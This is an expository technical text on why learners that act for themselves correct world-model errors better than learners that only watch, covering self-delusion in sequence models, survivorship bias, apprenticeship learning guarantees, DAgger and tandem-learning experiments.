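*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, so the expert always wins. A learner that doesn't know about the tip sees the expert open each box many times and always find a prize. It may conclude that opening either box brings a prize, but when it chooses for itself, it wins only half the time.

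As with the shutter and its warning light, the expert's private information confounds the records, and the watcher ends up with a false belief it may not have held before. The watcher would soon discover the error by opening boxes, with a 1/2 chance of finding a frog on the first attempt and a 7/8 chance of finding at least one in three attempts made in separate rounds.

Ortega and colleagues mainly study *sequence models*, programs that predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do with text. A model trained on the expert's records correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box, and that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. But when the model itself has to act, it picks a box at random, say box 1, adds that action to the record, and processes the record as if the expert had made the choice. It then assigns probability 1 to the prize being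 in box 1. Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for this error of treating one's own action as evidence about the world.

The remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions. Let c be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. After watching an expert, the learner should weigh each possible c by:

prior(c) × π(a | c) × P(o | a, c)

After acting for itself without knowing c, it should use only:

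prior(c) × P(o | a, c)

The term it drops, π(a | c), is the probability that the expert would take action a if c were true. The learner in the corridors used this term to infer the wall. The term is informative when the expert knows something the learner doesn't, but not when the learner chose the action.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied a repeated version with five levers. The expert knows which one is correct. After each pull, the learner gets a signal about whether the lever was right, but the signal is sometimes false.

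Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each other lever 2.5% of the time, and the signal is false 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever 3 at random and gets a signal that it is wrong. If the learner treats this pull as the expert's, the pull favours lever 3 over any other particular lever by 0.9/0.025, or 36 to 1. The signal counts against lever 3 by only 7 to 3, so the learner ends up favouring lever 3 by about 15 to 1 despite the signal. If the signal were false only 1% of the time, it would count against lever 3 by 99 to 1 and outweigh the pull.

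This explains the abrupt changes that Swamy and colleagues found in their simulations. A small change in how often the expert or the signal was wrong could turn a successful learner into one that repeated its first guess indefinitely and was right about one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. A second learner was identical except that it ignored the evidence from its own pulls, and it matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. Both learners had the same knowledge of the expert, so the comparison isolates intervention unusually well.

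Less accurate experts made self-delusion less likely. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, a pull shifts the odds by a factor of 6 rather than 36, so the signal can more easily correct the learner. A less skilled demonstrator can therefore be more useful to a learner, as with the expert who sometimes wanders into the wrong corridor.

More demonstrations from the same expert don't always solve this problem. If the model chooses box 2 during training in a round where the expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer can't substitute a record of a round in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize was in box 2 in that other round. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence. The learner needs a hypothesis about what the expert knew. A learner that finds out the expert had a tip can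 work out, without opening a box, that its own chance of choosing correctly is one half. The problem also becomes negligible if the learner's observations reveal the hidden fact clearly enough.

### Training a model on its own output

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue that further training on a model's own actions can repair self-delusion. They tested this with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten switches never changed, while those of the last five varied from game to game. The experts in the training records always knew the full code, so a model trained on those records learned to expect success after setting the last switches, even though it was guessing.

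Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures and trained it on the results. The gap between its predicted chance of the padlock opening and the true chance, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero when two distributions agree), fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training corrected the world model without much improving the policy, as one would expect when five switches remain unknown. The demonstrations were still valuable, since a model trained on random play without them was only 0.05% accurate.

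The outcomes are essential to this training. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text simply goes back into its training data, training on it will confirm the model's errors. For example, a model that has guessed the wrong author of a paper needs outside feedback that depends on whether the guess was right, because rereading the guess won't correct it.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem in which the hidden factor is the player's skill. In a game of three cards, a player who chooses three diamonds always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time. A model that imitates the winners among these players therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although a diamond is the better start for anyone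 who knows to keep choosing diamonds.

The model does continue correctly after an opening diamond, because every winner who opened with a diamond played two more. Training it on its own winning games raises the probability of an opening diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, and further rounds raise it to 2/3 and then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind approaches an optimal policy in finite games, provided the original players sometimes tried every action. When a model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of this training raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

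These games are small, and the paper's theory of self-delusion covers only simple hidden states. There is some evidence that larger models learn to distinguish their own actions from those of others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models given further training after their initial training on text concentrate their next predictions on fewer options when the preceding text is their own. This suggests that they recognise their own output, but a model could do so and still treat a guess as evidence.

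### Watching only the survivors

Demonstrations can also mislead when those who failed are no longer around to give them. Suppose 100 firms adopt a risky strategy, and half earn 10 while the other half earn 0 and close. Another 100 firms adopt a safe strategy and earn 6 each. Anyone who studies only the firms still in business sees an average of 10 for the risky strategy and 6 for the safe one, but the true averages are 5 and 6. Studying more of the surviving firms doesn't correct the ranking and makes it look more certain.

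Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, calls this the undersampling of failure. He argues that it can make risky practices look good even when they have no relation to performance across all firms. If the successful risky firms in the example earned 12, both strategies would have a true average of 6, but someone who saw only the survivors would still compare 12 with 6. Books and the business press worsen the problem by focusing on successful firms.

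*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) uses an invented example to separate these two stages of selection. Four of the five successes that a storyteller picks have a certain feature, but only six of all 17 successes have it. In the whole population, the feature is more common among failures than among successes. Collecting more success stories is therefore not enough, because even a complete set leaves out the comparison with failures.

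A watcher can sometimes correct for the missing failures. If it knows that 100 firms took the risk and only 50 remain, it can calculate the average of 5 without seeing the 50 that failed. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell thinks that statistical techniques could deal with a shortage of data, but that psychological biases stop people from using them. Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019), in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, report that examples of accidental success inspire risky decisions and can harm performance.

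Trying the strategy is a slow way to discover this error. A learner that expects 10 every time has a 1 in 8 chance of seeing nothing wrong in three attempts. Finding out that the risky strategy is worse on average takes much longer. Its results have a standard deviation of 5, so the learner needs about 100 attempts before the difference of 1 from the safe strategy equals two standard errors. With a list of the firms that closed, the learner could find this out without any attempts.

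## Guarantees for learners that add their own trials to a demonstration

A learner that plans with a mistaken world model can test it by accident, for example by heading for a shortcut that doesn't exist. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under certain assumptions these accidental tests are enough for a learner that has watched a teacher to do about as well as the teacher, without ever deliberately exploring.

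### Learning from failed attempts

Abbeel and Ng's method starts with a demonstration and then repeats a cycle:

1. A teacher does the task several times. The learner records what happened and how much reward the teacher earned.
2. The learner fits a world model to all the data it has so far.
3. It works out the best policy according to that model.
4. It runs this policy in the real environment. If it earns nearly as much as the teacher, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and goes back to step 2.

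In the two-corridor world, the learner watches the teacher go left but still believes in the short cut, so it walks right and hits the wall. It adds this trial to its data, plans again, goes left and stops.

Every failure of this kind must reveal an error in the model:

predicted reward of the learner's policy ≥ predicted reward of the teacher's policy ≈ teacher's actual reward > learner's actual reward

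The learner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it chose must do at least as well in its model. The demonstrations have already made the model accurate about the teacher's policy. If the learner still earns less reward than the teacher, the model must overestimate how well the learner's policy does.

To locate the error, Abbeel and Ng use the *Simulation Lemma*, which limits how far a model can misjudge a policy's total reward:

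error in predicted total reward ≤ H²εR + HηR

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and R is the largest reward per step. ε is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the situation-action pairs it describes well, and η is the chance that the policy reaches any other pair. With 10 steps, rewards of at most 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the model's prediction of the policy's total reward can be off by at most 0.2. If the prediction was too high by more than that, the policy must have more than a 1% chance of reaching a pair that the model describes badly. Running the policy a few more times therefore tends to collect data on those pairs.

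In a world with finitely many pairs, the failures eventually stop, because each visit to a badly modelled pair improves its estimate. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of failures grows at most as a fixed power of the number of situations, steps and so on, but their worst-case figures are enormous. With 10 situations, 2 actions, 10 steps, rewards of at most 1, an acceptable shortfall of 1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 17 trillion demonstrations. The proof explains why the failures stop, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a real learner needs.

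Earlier methods with comparable guarantees deliberately visited every reachable place that the model described poorly. Abbeel and Ng considered this too dangerous for their autonomous helicopter. Their first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and broke the rotor head in mid-air. None of the dozens of policies designed to fly well had deliberately made such violent movements, though such a policy can still crash if its model is wrong enough.

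The learner doesn't need to explore deliberately here only because it aims to match the teacher. If the right-hand corridor were open but the learner believed it was blocked, the learner would go left, match the teacher on its first attempt and stop. The method corrects optimistic errors that lead to failure but can leave pessimistic ones uncorrected, as in Sutton's maze.

### What the proof assumes

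The guarantees require the learner to know the reward for every situation, see which situation it is in, and be able to start again after a failure. The environment must either have finitely many situations and actions or follow equations that are linear in known features, with random noise of a known size. The balancing robot is an example of the linear kind, and one failed push was enough to correct its learner's model.

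In the linear case, all the data bear on the same few unknown numbers, so data from the learner's failures could in principle worsen the estimates it learned from the teacher. Abbeel and Ng prove that this is very unlikely. After enough demonstrations, the true numbers fit the data better than any seriously wrong ones. If their advantage in fit over a particular set of wrong numbers is *a*, the chance that later data ever erase it is at most exp(−a/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. For an advantage of 10σ², that is about 1 in 22,000, even if an adversary chooses the later situations. The argument works only if some setting of the numbers describes the environment correctly.

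Abbeel and Ng note that even a bad teacher's demonstrations are enough if they happen to visit the states that a good policy would visit. The learner needs the demonstrations to give it accurate predictions for at least one good policy, so that it can't overlook that policy while trying others that it wrongly predicts will do better.

### The price of a fixed set of demonstrations

No linear model describes a real helicopter exactly. Ross and Bagnell therefore asked what a learner can guarantee if every model available to it is at least slightly wrong. They began with a learner that collects all its data from one fixed source, such as an expert, then fits a model and plans with it once. If J is the expected total cost of a policy, so that lower is better, then:

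J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + ε_plan + ½(c_learner + c_expert) × K × ε_model

- ε_plan is how far the learner's policy falls short of the expert's *according to the model*. It is zero or less if the learner plans perfectly.
- ε_model is the model's average error on the data source, measured as the total difference between predicted and true probabilities for the next situation. It runs from 0 to 2.
- K converts errors in prediction into errors in total cost. If costs run from 0 to 1 and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, K is 90.
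- c is the *mismatch factor* of a policy. For each situation-action pair, divide how often the policy visits it by how often the data source does. The largest of these ratios is c.

Suppose an expert goes right at the entrance on one walk in a hundred, and the model is completely wrong about what follows, which is an error of 2. Counting only the choice at the entrance, the average error over the expert's walks is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the model looks 99% accurate. A learner that always goes right has a mismatch factor of 1/0.01 = 100, and multiplying the average error by this factor gives 2 again. If the expert never goes right, the average error is zero and the mismatch factor is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing, however well the model fits the demonstrations.

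The expert's factor is 1 when the data come from the expert. The learner's factor is more dangerous because nobody can know it before the learner has planned. Planning also tends to make it large, because it leads the learner to places whose value its model overestimates, like the imaginary short cut. This is usually called *model exploitation*, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as the model ranking two policies in the opposite order to the real environment.

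More data from the same source shrinks the error due to chance towards zero, but the error of the best available model remains, and the mismatch factor multiplies it. Ross and Bagnell construct examples in which the bound holds with equality, so a better proof couldn't remove the factor. A source that covered all situations and actions equally would keep the factor finite, but the factor would then grow with their number. This supports the qualified claim but also shows a risk, because a demonstration can leave an error hidden and a learner that plans is liable to choose the actions its model gets wrong.

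*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a learned world model of a simulated robot arm in which a grasp that missed a cube still ended with the cube attached to the arm. Better planning could not help, because the model predicted that the missed grasp would succeed. Training the model on the planner's own attempts, including these failures, and then retraining the planner raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6%. With a different world model, it rose from 66.6% to 84.8%.

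### Half from the expert, half from the learner

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep collecting data while the learner improves. In each round, half the new data come from running the learner's current policy and half from an exploration source, which can be the expert. The learner adds them to everything it has collected, fits a new model and plans again. After many rounds, it keeps the best policy it has found, for which:

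J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + ε_plan + c_expert × K × (ε_class + ε_regret)

The guarantee no longer includes the learner's mismatch factor. Half of each round's data come from the policy in use, so this policy can visit a state-action pair at most twice as often as the pair appears in the data. The expert's mismatch factor remains, because a learner can't expect to compete with a policy whose states and actions it has hardly seen.

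The model's error now has two parts. ε_class is the error of the best single model available, averaged over the data from all rounds. ε_regret is how much worse the learner's successive models did on each new round than that best model would have. With some fitting methods, ε_regret shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

If the method fails despite good planning and many rounds, then no available model fits the combined data well. The learner can detect this from its training error and needs a richer kind of model. A learner with a fixed set of demonstrations can't detect the problem this way.

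The model with the fewest errors isn't always the best one to plan with. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which only one decision matters. One model is right about that decision and wrong about everything else, while the other is wrong only about that decision. The second model has the lower prediction error, so ordinary fitting selects it, and the learner gets the decision wrong. Vemula and colleagues instead judge a model by whether the situations it predicts are as good or bad as the ones that actually follow. This leads to tighter guarantees, but it also allows a learner to succeed with a world model that is wrong about nearly everything.

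### The simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested their method in the helicopter simulator that Abbeel and Ng had used. Besides the two hovering tests, they included a manoeuvre called the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter had to circle a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing inwards.

The fixed-data learner again took all its data from one source, either the expert (with or without added variation) or points near the desired path. The iterative learner took half its data from one of these sources and half from its own flights. Abbeel and Ng's method used the expert in the first round and only the learner's own flights after that. Each method collected 5,000 observed steps for hovering without a delay in the controls, 10,000 for hovering with a delay and 50,000 for the funnel. Ross and Bagnell ran everything 20 times, with the same 20 random seeds for each method.

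The iterative learner beat the fixed-data learner in all three tasks, whichever data source the two shared, and given enough rounds it flew well with every source. When hovering, it eventually did better than the expert. The expert's controller relied on a linear approximation that was accurate near the hovering position, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from there. The iterative learner instead fitted its model to data from where the helicopter actually flew.

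Abbeel and Ng's method improved on its starting policy when hovering and then levelled off, and in the funnel it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round. In the hovering test without delay, the expert supplied 100 of the 5,000 steps (2%) for Abbeel and Ng's method and half for the iterative learner. When a model can't be accurate everywhere, fitting it to all the data tends to make it most accurate where most of the data come from. Suppose a control has an effect of 1.0 near the expert's flight path and 0.5 elsewhere, but the model can use only one value for both. Averaging over the data gives 0.75 if half come from the expert, but 0.51 if only 2% do, so in that case the expert's data barely affect the estimate.

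Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rules this out by assuming that at least one available model is correct, but none was in this experiment. The experiment is therefore evidence against discarding a demonstration after using it once. It is also evidence against relying only on watching, although it measured how well the helicopter flew, not how many errors remained in the model.

Similar mixtures of data work for robots that learn from camera images. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on expert demonstrations and the learner's own attempts, citing Ross and Bagnell for the idea. The learner used this model to search for corrections to a policy it had copied from the expert. It also learned which outcomes looked like the expert's, so nobody had to supply the reward. On 12 manipulation tasks, it consistently outperformed a learner that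 only copied the same demonstrations, and a gap remained even when the copying learner had 5 to 10 times as many. Since the better learner also planned ahead, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from its own trials.

### When to ask for a demonstration

Demonstrations take a teacher's time, and the learner gains nothing from some. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) describes a learner that receives a demonstration only when exploring alone would be much slower. Before each attempt, the learner tells the teacher how much reward it expects to earn. The teacher gives a demonstration only if this figure is clearly below what the teacher would earn.

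If the teacher earns 100 and the threshold is 95, a learner that expects 90 gets a demonstration. A learner that expects 120 gets none, even if it is about to earn 20. It will learn that its model is wrong when it earns less than it expected.

Two devices with switches show why this makes sense. The first is a combination lock with 20 switches and one correct setting. A cautious learner assumes that any setting it hasn't seen working will fail. One demonstration corrects its mistake about the right setting, whereas a search could take about a million attempts. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about Abbeel and Ng's work, makes the same argument for sequences of actions, which a novice may memorise in one viewing but would take exponentially long to find by accident.

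Walsh and colleagues show that a teacher who steps in whenever the learner does badly will waste demonstrations. In a simple version of their example, a door opens if any of several working switches is on, and the learner assumes every switch works until it sees otherwise. When the teacher turns on a working switch and the door opens, the learner sees what it expected. It learns only from failures, so it has to try a dead switch.

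A successful demonstration can therefore surprise a learner that expected failure, but not one that already expected success. Walsh and colleagues formalize this by proving that the number of demonstrations their learner needs depends on how many *pessimistic* mistakes it makes, which are mistakes that cause it to undervalue some policy. The learner can correct its optimistic mistakes without demonstrations in a reasonable number of steps. The qualified claim holds logically for the door, but the strong claim fails for the lock, where watching exposes the mistake far faster than trying.

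To get both benefits, the learner has to assume the best about any gap in its knowledge that it can recognise and quickly fill, and explore it. When a search would take too long, it has to make a cautious guess and rely on the teacher.

Walsh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of blocks. The learner had to discover the conditions each action required, a problem like the lock, and how often each action worked. A learner that only explored was always confident, so it never received a demonstration and spent a very long time trying to learn the conditions. A learner that was always cautious kept receiving demonstrations for several episodes after it had learned the conditions. The mixed learner used one demonstration to learn the conditions and found the probabilities by itself. In 30 runs, it received further demonstrations only twice.

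In a second test, the teacher was an expert at hunting a monster but ignored the berries nearby, which were also worth points. The mixed learner found the berries first. As it discovered how badly it hunted, its expected score fell below the teacher's threshold, and the teacher showed it how to hunt. It ended up both hunting and gathering berries, while the cautious learner copied the hunting and rarely discovered the berries.

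### Asking the expert about one's own mistakes

*DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation) is a method for copying an expert's policy in which the learner also acts for itself. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how the learner runs its current policy, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers so far. This corrects the policy but may leave the learner's world model unchanged. Ross and Bagnell later extended DAgger to world models. In their version, the learner observes what its actions led to instead of asking an expert what it should have done.

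DAgger is meant to stop small errors from building up. A learner that copies an expert may make a mistake, reach a situation the expert never met and then make more mistakes. According to the standard calculation, repeated in *ARM-IRL* (2025), a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, compared with an average of one if the learner stayed on the expert's route. DAgger's guarantees hold only if the learner can achieve a low error in the situations it visits and the expert's corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

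Foster and colleagues (2024) weakened the case for DAgger by showing that if the learner can represent the expert's policy, then in general no method of asking questions needs fewer expert trajectories than plain copying. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied that expert input should be counted by situation rather than by trajectory, since a learner can ask about a single situation. Let R be the total reward at stake and μ the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. Asking is more efficient than copying as long as one answer takes well under R/μ times as much expert effort as one step of a demonstration. If 100 points are at stake and a mistake loses at most 5, R/μ is 20, so an answer can take several times as much effort as a demonstrated step and still be worthwhile. If one mistake can lose everything, the advantage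 disappears. In four simulated movement tasks, Li and Zhang's learner often matched copying with half as many labelled situations.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found another advantage of interaction for learners too simple to represent everything the expert does. Such a learner may try to match the expert's reward by estimating how good each action is, without copying every choice. Viano and colleagues prove that it can do this efficiently if it can ask the expert about the situations it reaches. With demonstrations alone, an important class of these learners can fail to match the expert even with unlimited data, because they leave the expert's route and reach situations the demonstrations don't cover. Like Li and Zhang's result, this is about finding a good policy, so it is only indirect evidence about errors in a world model.

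### What each kind of data is worth

Recent theory also puts a rate of exchange on recorded data and the learner's own trials. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, studied learners that begin with N₀ recorded attempts and then make N₁ of their own. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final policy falls short of the best one by about:

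1 / √(N₀/C + N₁)

C measures how poorly the records cover the best policy, and it equals 1 if they come from that policy. In that case, a learner with 900 records and 100 attempts of its own has a shortfall of about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the 100 attempts alone. If C is 9, the 900 records help only as much as 100 more attempts would, and the shortfall is 0.07.

The reward that the learner loses *while* it is learning, called its *regret*, follows a different formula:

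N₁ / √(N₀/C′ + N₁)

Here C′ measures how poorly the records cover the *worse* policies. If the records don't cover those policies at all, C′ can be infinite, and the learner loses about 10 units of reward over its own 100 attempts, as it would with no records. If C′ is 3, the loss falls to 5. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either formula by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In the two-corridor world, records of the expert walking left help the learner eventually settle on the left, but it needs records of someone else walking into the wall to avoid doing so itself.

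Other guarantees, closer to Abbeel and Ng's, don't require deliberate exploration. According to *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025), Song and colleagues (2023) showed that a learner with both kinds of data can keep its regret over T attempts to about √T without favouring untried actions. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) proves a similar result for environments that the learner can't fully observe, provided there are enough records and they cover the best policy well enough. In both cases the learner loses less and less reward per attempt, but it doesn't have to correct mistakes about places it has no reason to visit. In the analysis of *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), more demonstrations reduce both the regret and the chance that the learner ever meets a situation-action pair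 they cover poorly, so the learner performs well partly because it seldom strays from what the expert demonstrated.

That becomes a weakness if something pushes the learner off its route. Many current systems make this weakness harder to notice because they avoid actions whose results their model is unsure about. Abbeel and Ng's learner discovers its optimistic mistakes by acting on them, but a cautious learner never does so and leaves them undiscovered. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that accuracy during normal operation guarantees accuracy after a disturbance only if the situations that follow the disturbance also occur often enough in normal operation.

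Chen and colleagues therefore bring back deliberate exploration in a limited form. They train two policies that share one world model. A cautious policy does the task, and an explorer takes over for 150 of the 500 steps in each practice run. The explorer looks for situations where the model's predictions are uncertain but from which the cautious policy could still recover. On eight simulated tasks, this generally improved imitation for the same amount of real experience and made the learner more robust to disturbances. However, the learner uses the same imperfect world model to judge whether it could recover, so that judgment can also be wrong.

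## Experiments giving two artificial learners the same data

The guarantees for learners that add their own trials mostly compare learners with different data, so they leave open whether it matters who produced the data. Researchers can test this directly by letting one learning program act, giving a second program the same records, and comparing how well the two perform.

### The tandem effect

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup ran an early version of this experiment with a simulated robot that learns to hop. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), two copies of the same learning program started with different random settings. One copy controlled the robot for a million time steps, and both copies trained on all the data from those steps. The copy that never controlled the robot did much worse in every trial.

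Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a general method called *tandem* learning. Both learners train on the same data, but only one chooses the actions that generate it, just as only the front rider steers a tandem bicycle. They took inspiration from Held and Hein's 1963 experiment, in which one kitten's movements determined what two kittens saw.

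In each of 57 Atari video games, Ostrovski and colleagues had an active learner play 200 rounds of a million steps each. The passive learner trained on the same examples in the same order, and differed only in its random starting point. After each round, the researchers tested both learners by having each play alone for 500,000 steps. The passive learner generally failed to learn adequately, even though the same data were enough for the active learner. The researchers call this the *tandem effect*, and they also found it with other learning programs and in simpler control tasks.

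The learners in the Atari experiments have no world model in the full sense. They only estimate each action's value, which is the total reward to expect after taking it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. A wrong estimate is a wrong expectation about the world, but it concerns only the total reward and not the events that lead to it. The Atari results are therefore only indirect evidence about errors in world models.

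After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations, on average across the games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active learner preferred and less similar for other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive learner greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

For example, suppose a building has one corridor that leads to the exit and ten that are blocked. Each learner mistakes three of the blocked corridors, picked at random, for short cuts. The active learner tries its three, finds them blocked and corrects itself. The passive learner sees the same three failures, but on average they expose only 0.9 of its own three mistakes, because most of them are in corridors it never meant to use. The chance that they expose all three is 1 in 120. Real learners of the same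 design probably share more mistakes than this, so the example may exaggerate the difference.

Both learners have the same data, so the amount of coverage cannot explain the gap between them. Confounding is also unlikely to explain it, because the passive learner sees the same screens that the active learner used to choose its actions. The learners differ in how well the data fit each of them.

### Three possible causes

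Ostrovski and colleagues tested three explanations for the tandem effect, starting with *bootstrapping*, which means using one estimate to correct another. After an action, the learner sees the reward for a single step, so it moves its estimate of the action's value towards:

reward + γ × estimated value of the best next action

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the estimate on the right is too high, the error spreads to the estimate for the previous action. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the passive learner's estimates in this formula with the active learner's, so both trained towards the same targets. The passive learner then stopped overestimating values relative to the active learner, but it still learned poorly in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

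The second explanation is that the data contain too few examples of the actions the active learner doesn't prefer. The active learner sometimes acts at random, and when Ostrovski and colleagues made it do so more often, the passive learner came closer to the active learner's score. Making the game itself less predictable, by sometimes repeating the previous action, had no substantial effect, as one would expect if the data lack examples of other actions. Letting the passive learner learn from a longer stretch of past play helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline.

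Third, the learners use a neural network to estimate all their values. Every adjustment the network makes for one situation can change its estimates for others, unlike in a table that stores each value separately. Ostrovski and colleagues let the two learners share some of the network's five layers, which only the active learner's training could change. The more layers they shared, the better the passive learner did, and when it trained only the last layer, it performed as well as the active learner. The effect of network size is less clear, because the paper's main text and appendix describe opposite trends for both width and depth.

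Sparse data and a flexible network together harm the passive learner through the same mismatch between data and policy that appears in Ross and Bagnell's bound. If the learner overestimates the value of an action that its partner rarely takes, its average error on the data stays small, but it may choose that action every time.

Further training on the same data didn't close the gap between the passive learner and the active one. The passive learner did worse when it made more updates for each update of the active learner. When it trained to match all of the active learner's estimates, including those for actions the active learner hadn't taken, the gap shrank greatly and vanished in some games, though not in others. An expert who explains what the other options are worth can evidently teach more than one who only acts.

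### A copy that gets worse

Ostrovski and colleagues used a *forked* tandem to rule out the possibility that the passive learner had a bad start. They trained one learner for part of the usual time and then made an exact copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy went on training on the original's games.

When the copy split from the original, the two had the same skill, and the data matched exactly how the copy itself would play. Even so, the copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. The original's data now came from a single policy and included few examples of other actions. Once training had pushed the copy's estimate for a rarely taken action too high, the copy would choose that action, and the original's data would contain little to correct the estimate.

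The decline was slower, though similar in the end, when the copy trained on the last million steps recorded before the split. Those steps came from a policy that was still changing, so they included more varied actions.

Ostrovski and colleagues also removed bootstrapping in the forked design. The copy trained only to predict the total reward that the original went on to earn. Its predictions became accurate on the original's games, but its play still collapsed. A fresh network trained in the same way also predicted well but never played better than chance.

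Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much experience of its own a passive learner needs by mixing games it had played itself into its training data. The tandem effect shrank substantially when these games made up 10% to 20% of the data, and disappeared when they made up half.

### Repeating the experiment with a world model

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the design with learners that do have an explicit world model. They used DreamerV3, a program that works in a cycle:

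1. It acts in the environment and records what happens.
2. It trains its world model on sequences from these records.
3. It trains its policy on imagined sequences that the world model generates.

Chen and colleagues compared the active learner, which carries out all three steps, with two learners that skip the first. The *tandem* learner trains its world model on the same examples as the active learner, in the same order. The *passive* learner has the active learner's complete record from the start and draws examples from it at random.

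They ran these learners on 31 tasks, each for a million steps with three random starting points. The tasks included making simulated animals run, moving objects with a robot arm and playing simplified Atari games. Some tasks came in two versions, one with camera images and one with direct measurements such as positions.

The active learner generally did best, and the tandem learner usually did worse than the passive one. Both non-acting learners also made larger errors when predicting their own practice runs. However, each learner's runs pass through different situations, so a larger error may come from a worse model or from a less familiar route. It doesn't show that the learner's model was worse everywhere.

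The passive learner's one advantage was that it could study successful attempts from the beginning, while the active learner had to produce some first. The passive learner therefore improved faster at first in a few tasks, and it solved the simplified version of Space Invaders sooner. This goes against the strong claim, because here a record of somebody else's play was enough.

### How acting on an error corrects it

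Chen and colleagues attribute the active learner's advantage to a feedback loop. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts a high reward in some part of the environment. The policy trains inside the model, so it learns to go there. When the active learner next acts in the real environment, it visits that part and finds no reward. The data from this visit correct the model, and in the next round of imagined training the policy no longer learns to go there.

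A learner that never acts also trains its policy to seek the false reward, but it never goes there and finds the reward missing. Later training may strengthen the mistake, because each imagined visit seems to succeed. Fujimoto and colleagues had described the same process of correction in learners without a world model, where acting on an overestimated value leads the learner to the data that correct it.

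The active learner here pursues rewards and tests its model only as a by-product, as Abbeel and Ng's learner did. Its loop, like theirs, can leave pessimistic errors uncorrected.

In one of the tasks, a ball had to travel from the top left of a maze to a goal at the bottom right. Only the active learner succeeded. Chen and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted how often the active learner had visited each one during training. They then looked at the path each learner took after training:

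| Learner | Median number of earlier visits to the cells on its path |
|---|---|
| Active | 650 |
| Passive | 54.5 |
| Tandem | 37 |

All three counts come from the active learner's record. The other two learners had plenty of data about the maze, but much less about the places where their own policies took them. With a median of 54.5, the record still had some data on most of these places, though only a little.

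In one run, the passive learner's model produced a blurred picture of the ball close to the goal when the ball was elsewhere. A policy that acts on such a picture can choose bad actions, which move the ball to more unfamiliar places, where the model is even less reliable. Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic cycle.

But both non-acting learners first turned the wrong way before the ball reached unfamiliar ground, in places where their models still predicted well. Chen and colleagues think the learners' policies had already been spoiled by earlier training on false imagined rewards in other situations, so an accurate model of the current situation didn't prevent the mistake.

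### When both learners share one world model

To separate the effect of the world model from that of the policy, Chen and colleagues gave the tandem learner the active learner's world model, updated at every training step. The tandem learner then had to train only its policy. This removed nearly all of the gap between the two learners in a task with a hopping robot, but a large gap remained in a task with a four-legged robot.

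The difference between the learners' world models is therefore not the whole cause. Their policies also started out and developed differently. The active learner kept correcting the shared model in the places its own policy visited, but the model could still be wrong in places the tandem policy favored.

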